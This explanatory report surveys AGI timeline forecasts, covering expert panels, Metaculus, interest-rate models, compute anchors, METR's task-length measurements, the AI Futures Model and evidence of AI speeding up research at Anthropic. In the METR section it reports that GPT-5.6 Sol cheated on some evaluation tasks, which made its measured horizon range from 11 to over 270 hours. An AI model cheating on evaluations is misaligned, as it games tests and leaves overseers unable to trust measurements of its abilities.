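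The panelists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not when it would arrive. This gives the question a clear way to resolve, but the panel might take years to agree about a system that already met the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported forecasts of what panelists would say as if they were ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected the post after readers pointed out the error.

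Even so, the superforecasters seem to have raised their estimates considerably. Their 2026 answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047, compared with 21% by 2050 in the tournament. The definitions and the people differ, so these figures give only a rough measure of the change. A cleaner comparison comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in mid-2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026. On a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

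### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a probability distribution on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and revise it at any time. The site combines the entries into a community forecast. Participants compete mainly for points and a public track record, so they have some reason to keep their forecasts current, although they wait a long time for points on distant questions.

Two of the site's questions supply most of the "Metaculus dates for AGI" that people quote. To count as "weakly general", a single AI system must:

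- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages;
- learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within about 100 hours of play.

The criteria for "general AI" are stricter. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and can use images and sound. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average at least 90% on the MMLU test with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

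Both lists pass the recognition test better than most definitions of AGI, because an observer could check every item. But the items are tasks that seemed hard around 2020, and none concerns research, management or the economy. Either question could also stay open only because nobody had run the required Turing test or model-car test.

The forecasts have shortened dramatically. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median for AGI fell from 50 years away in 2020 to about five. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* described an earlier stage of the shift, when the weaker milestone stood at January 2026, about 25 years sooner than the forecast from early 2020. That date has now passed. An earlier 2026 forecast on Metaculus was 23 June 2028, and by October it was 3 September 2027:

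| Metaculus question | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 |

The site had listed exactly the same figures in July, so they probably reflect opinion in the summer.

Metaculus users also estimate the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, with a median of 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Superintelligence might even come first if an AI could surpass everyone at mental work before a robot could build the car. Still, these estimates are a good reason not to treat "general AI" on Metaculus as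 the last step before a singularity.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a community forecast can shift entirely because different people are forecasting, even if no one has changed their mind. This is a serious worry for a site open to all, because excitement about AI may attract people who already expect AGI soon. The post tracks individuals instead, and finds that some did change their minds, in both directions. Several researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier.

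### What interest rates might reveal

Investors can lose money if they are wrong, which is a stronger incentive than points or a flat $50. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish propose inferring investors' expectations from real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. Share prices are less useful because AI that speeds up growth could raise profits but also make investors value distant profits less, and AI that killed everyone would make shares worthless.

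The standard formula, with the risk of extinction written as a separate term, is

r = ρ + θg + h

where r is the real interest rate and ρ measures impatience. The growth rate of consumption is g, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. The hazard h is the yearly chance of extinction. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract lenders, so the argument works whether AI turns out well or badly.

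If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and h is zero, the real interest rate is 2% when growth is 1% a year. Chow and colleagues considered that close to the level in advanced economies at the time. When growth is 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI, the real interest rate is 31%.

A rate of 31% would apply only once fast growth had begun, however, and investors today are unsure whether it will begin at all. Suppose a 30-year bond will pay one dollar, and growth might jump from 1% to 30% after ten years. Without the jump, the dollar is worth e^(−0.02×30), or about 55 cents today. With the jump, it is worth e^(−0.02×10 − 0.31×20), or less than a fifth of a cent. Weighting the two values by their probabilities gives the bond's price, and the price gives its yearly rate:

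| Chance that fast growth starts in ten years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 21.3% |

Replacing fast growth with extinction in year ten gives almost the same rates, except in the last row, where nobody would lend at all.

If investors were nearly certain of transformative AI, the rise in real interest rates would be obvious. But a one-in-five chance adds only 0.7 percentage points, and a change in government borrowing could easily produce or hide a movement of that size. In the forum post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Given the numbers above, low rates are decent evidence that investors were not confident of transformative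 AI, but much weaker evidence that they ruled it out.

The link between growth and interest rates has some empirical support. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries and found that real interest rates over ten years or more tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. But the data cover only ordinary differences in growth, so applying the result to 30% growth relies on the theory.

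The theory has exceptions, several of which Chow and colleagues discuss. If AI makes the future more uncertain as well as richer on average, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. If people care only about how much they have compared with others, growth that benefits everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New goods could also encourage saving, since someone who expects to be able to buy an extra fifty years of healthy life in 2045 has a strong reason to save, however rich they will be by then. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Given these exceptions, expectations of fast growth need not raise interest rates, but the theory still predicts that expectations of extinction would.

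*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, because those who own more at that point will control more of the AI labour. This competition would itself raise interest rates, making low rates even harder to reconcile with an early date.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025; revised July 2026), the most direct test so far, examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The simple theory predicts that they should rise if a better model makes fast growth or extinction seem nearer.

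To check whether the releases were good news about AI, Andrews and Farboodi used the Metaculus question on general AI. The community's forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13, and rates fell mainly around the 17. The statistical evidence is moderate. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after correcting for the number of bonds tested, a fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time under one set of assumptions and 8% under another. In a window of 30 days, the result is not statistically significant.

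Under the standard theory, the fall in rates would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth, more uncertainty, or a lower chance of something extreme such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors expect faster growth. Gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of their income and buy more bonds, or faster growth may make the US government a safer borrower. Their data cannot settle which explanation is right. The study offers some evidence that investors take AI's long-run effects seriously, but it undermines the attempt to get a date from the level of rates, because if good news about AI can push rates down, low rates don't have to mean that investors expect a late date.

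### Comparing the answers

AI researchers in 2023 and superforecasters in 2026 both forecast 2047. The match is a coincidence, because the researchers were forecasting when machines would do every task, including physical ones, and the superforecasters were forecasting when AI would do desk work, assuming that it comes this century. Even a match on the same milestone would be weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters read the same news and each other's forecasts, and reciprocal scoring rewards them for predicting one another's answers.

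Researchers also overestimate how much they agree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, only 10% answered "a lot", although the forecasts ranged from a few years to never.

Disagreement among people who answer the same question at the same time is more informative, because wording can't explain it. Adamczewski reports that when researchers estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, the middle 70% of their answers ranged from 4% to 75%. The evidence available in 2023 evidently didn't lead informed people to agree on a date, and Ord treats such disagreement as a reason to plan for a wide range of dates. The spread doesn't show that all the dates are equally likely, because some researchers may have reasoned better than others.

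Disagreement between sources is harder to interpret because they asked different questions. The panel's medians are 17 to 20 years later than the Metaculus date for general AI, but the panel was asked about AI that beats strong professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price, while Metaculus users were asked about AI that passes a list of tests and builds a model car. In the AI Impacts survey, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the answer by 69 years within a single population. Measuring how much the panel and the Metaculus users really disagree about AI would require putting both questions to both groups.

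## Models of computing power and trends in AI task length

Forecasters who build a quantitative model, unlike survey respondents, have to write down the assumptions behind their date, so critics can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. Older models estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and when somebody could afford it. Newer models extrapolate a trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

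### Computing power and the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report on transformative AI (TAI). The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate how much computation it might take to train a machine that could do comparable work.

The simplest of these "anchors" is a human lifetime. If the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a person who has lived for thirty years (roughly 10⁹ seconds) has used about 10²⁴ calculations to learn what they know. At the other extreme, Cotra counted all the computation that nervous systems performed over evolution, since that is what it took to produce the brain.

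Other anchors are estimates of how much training an artificial neural network would need if it were about as large as the brain, or had about as many adjustable numbers as the genome can hold. The amount depends on how long the system has to act before it finds out whether it did well. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to manage a project may have to work for a long time before it gets any.

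Together, these anchors span 10²⁴ to 10⁵² calculations, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and compared the result with a projection of how much computation a developer could afford as hardware became cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. The model put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

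Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, which turned out to be much too slow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Over ten years, an eight-month halving time reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 33,000, compared with 16 for a halving time of two and a half years.

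In 2022, before that estimate came out, Cotra revised her own median to 2040. She kept the model but changed her judgement about its inputs. She lowered her bar for transformative AI, because AI that automated AI research might be enough. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice, and she had seen deep learning, the method behind modern AI, keep improving as developers used more computing power. Her new 80% interval ran from 2026 to 2077.

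Better data on algorithms can't show whether the brain is the right benchmark, because the designs engineers find might need far less or far more computation to learn than a brain uses.

### Treating research as a series of trials

In 2021, Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast AI without any theory of what it requires. His "semi-informative priors" describe what people should believe if they know only when AI research began, how much effort has gone into it, and that nobody has succeeded yet.

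The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of something from its record. If *n* trials have all failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Counting each year of AI research as a trial, the rule would have given researchers an even chance of success in their very first year, which is absurd. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number *m*, so that the chance of success in the first year is 1/*m*. After *n* failures, the chance of success within the next *k* years is then

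*k* / (*n* + *m* + *k* − 1)

AI became a field in 1956, so there had been 64 failures by 2020. If *m* is 300, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/(64 + 300 + 15), or about 4%. Laplace's original rule, with *m* equal to 2, gives 20%. Davidson also tried counting trials by researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years, so that years with more effort count for more, and settled on a central estimate of about 8%. In Epoch AI's summary, the approach gives an 11% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100.

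The formula is a useful check on people who think that some date is obvious, but its estimate changes very slowly. With *m* at 300, the chance of success within ten years was 2.7% in 2020, and six more years without success reduce it to 2.6% in 2026. ChatGPT and later developments don't affect the estimate, because it depends only on whether somebody has succeeded. A forecaster who can look at what AI systems do has no reason to ignore that evidence, and Davidson no longer does. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster.

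### Why the ranges are so wide

Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted five such models, including Cotra's and Davidson's, and averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to the models staff trusted more. The combined 80% interval ran from 2032 to 3022.

Suppose that training a certain AI takes an amount of computation *R*, that a developer can afford an amount *C* today, and that *C* grows by a factor of *g* every year. The wait in years is

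log(*R*/*C*) / log(*g*)

Here *C* should be effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If the requirement *R* is uncertain by a factor of *u*, the date is uncertain by log(*u*)/log(*g*) years, where *g* is the factor by which *C* grows each year.

| Uncertainty in the requirement | Effective compute grows tenfold a year | Grows about threefold a year |
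|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 3 years | 6 years |
| A millionfold | 6 years | 12 years |
| 10²⁸, the full range of Cotra's anchors | 28 years | 56 years |

Fast growth therefore makes the forecast date more precise as well as earlier, even if nobody learns more about the compute requirement. Some of the growth in effective compute comes from rising AI budgets, which can't grow faster than the economy forever. Once they slow down, each remaining factor of ten takes longer, making the date later and less precise. This is one reason models of this kind give a fair chance to the next few years but still have a long tail past 2100.

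Better estimates of the brain's computing power would hardly improve the forecast, since Cotra's anchors differ by far more than any plausible error in those estimates. Forecasters can do better by measuring what AI can already do and how quickly that is changing.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizons are the most widely used measurements of this kind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR produces them. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can score the results. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work quickly. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.

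Each AI system then attempts every task six times. METR checks for cheating and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. In a simple form, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *b* sets how steeply success falls off with length. *H* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *H*. If *b* is 1 and *H* is eight hours, the AI succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is two hours.

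The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours when METR first measured it. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

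METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated earlier results. The table also includes the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which she wrote after moving to METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
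| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 on, the horizon doubled about every seven months. The doubling time was 131 days (a little over four months) from 2023 on and 89 days from 2024 on.

The widening intervals show that the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

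Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. Metavert reports that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

METR published its next set of evaluations in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none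 of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 much closer to that standard than models from a year earlier.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift a forecast by only about five months at a four-month doubling time, since a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used better people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

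*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Raising the length of task AI can do from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours. In 2023, GPT-4 was near the bottom of the easier range, so some of the rapid growth in task length since then may reflect only a small gain in ability. This is a reason to be careful with the fastest doubling times.

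### From a working day to a working year

An extrapolation needs a starting point, a target and a doubling time. If the target is a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours, an AI with an eight-hour horizon would need a 250-fold improvement, which is almost exactly eight doublings. This would take 32 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 56 months if it doubles every seven.

The same calculation from METR's measurements in 2026 gives:

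| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), 12 hours | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), cheating counts as failure, 11.3 hours | 7.5 | 30 months | 52 months |
| The same, cheating left out, 71 hours | 4.8 | 19 months | 34 months |
| The same, cheating counts as success, 270 hours | 2.9 | 12 months | 20 months |

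Starting from Opus 4.6, the trend reaches tasks a working year long in August 2028 at the faster pace or June 2030 at the slower one. Starting from GPT-5.6 Sol, the date ranges from June 2027 to October 2030, depending on the pace and on which of three scoring methods is used. Because growth is exponential, even a 24-fold disagreement about the starting point changes the date by only a year and a half at the faster pace, just as a millionfold uncertainty in computing power can shift a forecast by only six years.

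An AI that reached 2,000 hours on METR's tasks would not necessarily be able to do a year of anybody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people who set the times had about as much background as a new hire. Real work depends on knowing the project and the people, and a program usually can't score the results.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks with those on internal work at OpenAI and Google, using figures the companies published about AI use by their own staff. For the same models, Naam calculates that the horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmarks implied 26.7 hours, while the internal figures come to roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The OpenAI data come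 from its *Research acceleration* (2026), and Newsroom America confirms that OpenAI found its models weaker on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, real work would lag about 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam argues that they grow more slowly, which would make the lag much longer. But the 26.7-hour figure is an estimate from general benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. The 80% threshold is also harsh for messy work, because even a perfect AI would barely reach it if a fifth of the internal tasks were impossible as stated. Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but it is much weaker evidence about the speed of progress because it covers only a few months.

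### Whether the doublings get shorter

All these extrapolations assume that each doubling takes as long as the one before. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave a lot of weight to a "superexponential" curve instead, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *d* months, all the future doublings together take

*d* + 0.9*d* + 0.81*d* + … = 10*d*

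so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. This is hyperbolic growth again. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, AI can complete tasks of any length in less than four years, however short its horizon is today:

| Horizon today | Time to 2,000 hours, constant doublings | Time to 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 49 months | 31 months |
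| 1 minute | 76 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 103 months | 41 months |

An AI limited to one-second tasks would become able to do tasks that take a working year just ten months later than an AI that could do one-hour tasks.

One of the blogger titotal's central complaints in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025) was that the choice of curve largely determined the forecast, while the measured horizons had little effect on it. When titotal extended the curve backwards, it also fitted METR's past data badly. There were so few data points that many other curves would have fitted them and produced very different forecasts. titotal also found errors in the code and the published charts.

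The forecasters acknowledged some of the errors but defended a curve that bends upwards. They argued that a capable person with enough time can work on a project of any length, so AI that matches people at everything would have no limit on task length, and its horizon must become infinite at some date. They also expected later doublings to require fewer new skills. Somebody who can run a one-year project already knows most of what a two-year project takes, while going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks may require learning to plan.

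Cotra makes the argument more concrete. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and people almost always divide a year-long one. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of AI managers and workers might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size. But Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that people can do without knowing the whole might itself take two months.

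These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend at some point, but they don't show that it has begun to, and they don't support the 10% figure that produced the early dates. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. Titotal had the stronger argument about what the data could establish.

The forecasters have since moved closer to that view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They write that there may be no finite horizon that corresponds to an automated coder, the AI for which a company would give up its human programmers, and that people who disagree about how the curve bends get vastly different dates.

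### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which tries to represent how AI progress happens. It works roughly as follows:

1. The forecaster projects how much computing power and how many human researchers the leading company will have each year.
2. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need, then extends the trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it.
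3. Before that point, AI can do some coding tasks and not others. The model combines the work of people and AI into a total amount of coding labour.
4. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much it learns from each one.
5. What it learns makes algorithms more efficient, although each further gain is harder to find. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and later at research taste, and the calculation returns to step 3.

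The fourth step limits how much an automated coder can achieve. Suppose, to simplify, that a research project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 20 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/20, or 52.5%, of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.9 times. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. Researchers can get around part of this limit by choosing better experiments or designing smaller ones, so the model treats research taste separately.

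Davidson considers it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow the feedback loop once AI has taken over the labour, and describes an intelligence explosion as "far from inevitable". The most important open question about the loop may be how much this shortage would limit it. Diminishing returns could also slow the loop.

The first revision, in April 2026, mostly changed the numbers in step 2. The AI Futures Project had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months for the time horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5, after new models continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him when he used it. That change removes 1.6 doublings, which makes his forecast date a little over six months earlier at the new pace.

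### Coding speed-up and revenue

The August 2026 revision added two other ways to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead prefer the one based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model allows the trend to speed up and gives similar results. Changing one number at a time in the simple version shows which of them matter:

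| Change | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The requirement now makes only a few months' difference, though it was the great weakness of the time-horizon method. Present uplift is now the problem, because the evidence on it is thin and contradictory. An earlier METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, staff at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave an average answer of 4.

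The doubling time also rests largely on Anthropic's surveys, in which the average reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, this means that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of the models, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. They accept that employees probably exaggerate, but argue that a constant exaggeration would not create a rising trend. Kokotajlo raised his own estimate to five months, partly in deference to other researchers who thought progress was slower.

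Experiments could eventually replace such surveys. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI systems on one task, so it didn't measure the uplift over working without AI, but repeating it with each new model would show how fast uplift is growing.

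The other new method relates the leading company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. The guess can be rough, because if revenue grows sixfold a year, an error of a factor of two moves the date by less than five months. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers, none of which is strong evidence of whether AI can replace programmers.

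All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method depends on numbers he chose by judgement after years of publishing forecasts on the same question. The three forecasters admit that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing their numbers. Lifland did look at the output of the simple uplift model before settling on his numbers for it.

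Their final forecasts, after adjusting for things the model leaves out, still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasts differ mainly in their late dates, which are forty years apart. Lifland and Halstead both moved the model's dates later to allow for unforeseen mistakes and obstacles. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, choosing a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and now thinks his own date was better. He also suspects that a shortage of good training data could slow progress. In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of new evidence that AI was speeding up research inside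 one company.

The August revision also made the fastest takeoffs less likely by adding a delay to each cycle of AI improvement. A better algorithm now improves AI only after the company trains a new model, whereas in the earlier version it did so as soon as it was discovered.

All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had been unclear about this and disagreed over what they were predicting, so in August they agreed to leave out laws, treaties and voluntary pauses. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down should therefore expect an automated coder later than the table indicates.

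## Measured acceleration of research inside AI companies

Forecasters modelling AI progress in mid-2026 needed to know how much AI was already speeding up AI research, and they mostly had to rely on employees' own estimates. Such estimates depend on what people are asked to estimate. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools in May, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR had tentative reasons to doubt even those gains.

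Code output is also an unreliable measure of acceleration. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that AI made researchers somewhat more than twice as productive.

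A more direct approach is to measure how quickly a company's models are improving, then ask how much of any speed-up AI caused. METR did this for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and in November OpenAI published data that make part of the same analysis possible.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

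The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval is based on only one way of analysing the scores. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic instead optimises more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would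 not be surprising.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and thought that other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. One Anthropic employee favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

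There is some reason to trust METR's judgement anyway. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own forecast, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Still, the public evidence is mainly one index, and the claim that AI caused the acceleration rests on METR's word.

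Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold based on a doubling, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

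### Other explanations for the faster progress

The scores might show a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Claude Mythos Preview was far better than the models before it, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with more computing power than the long-run trend implied. If so, progress would slow again as computing power returned to trend.

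Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit this story, but the unreleased models that METR included do not, because they continue to improve at the faster pace. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope. This made the new slope 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks later. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double, but the error bars are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

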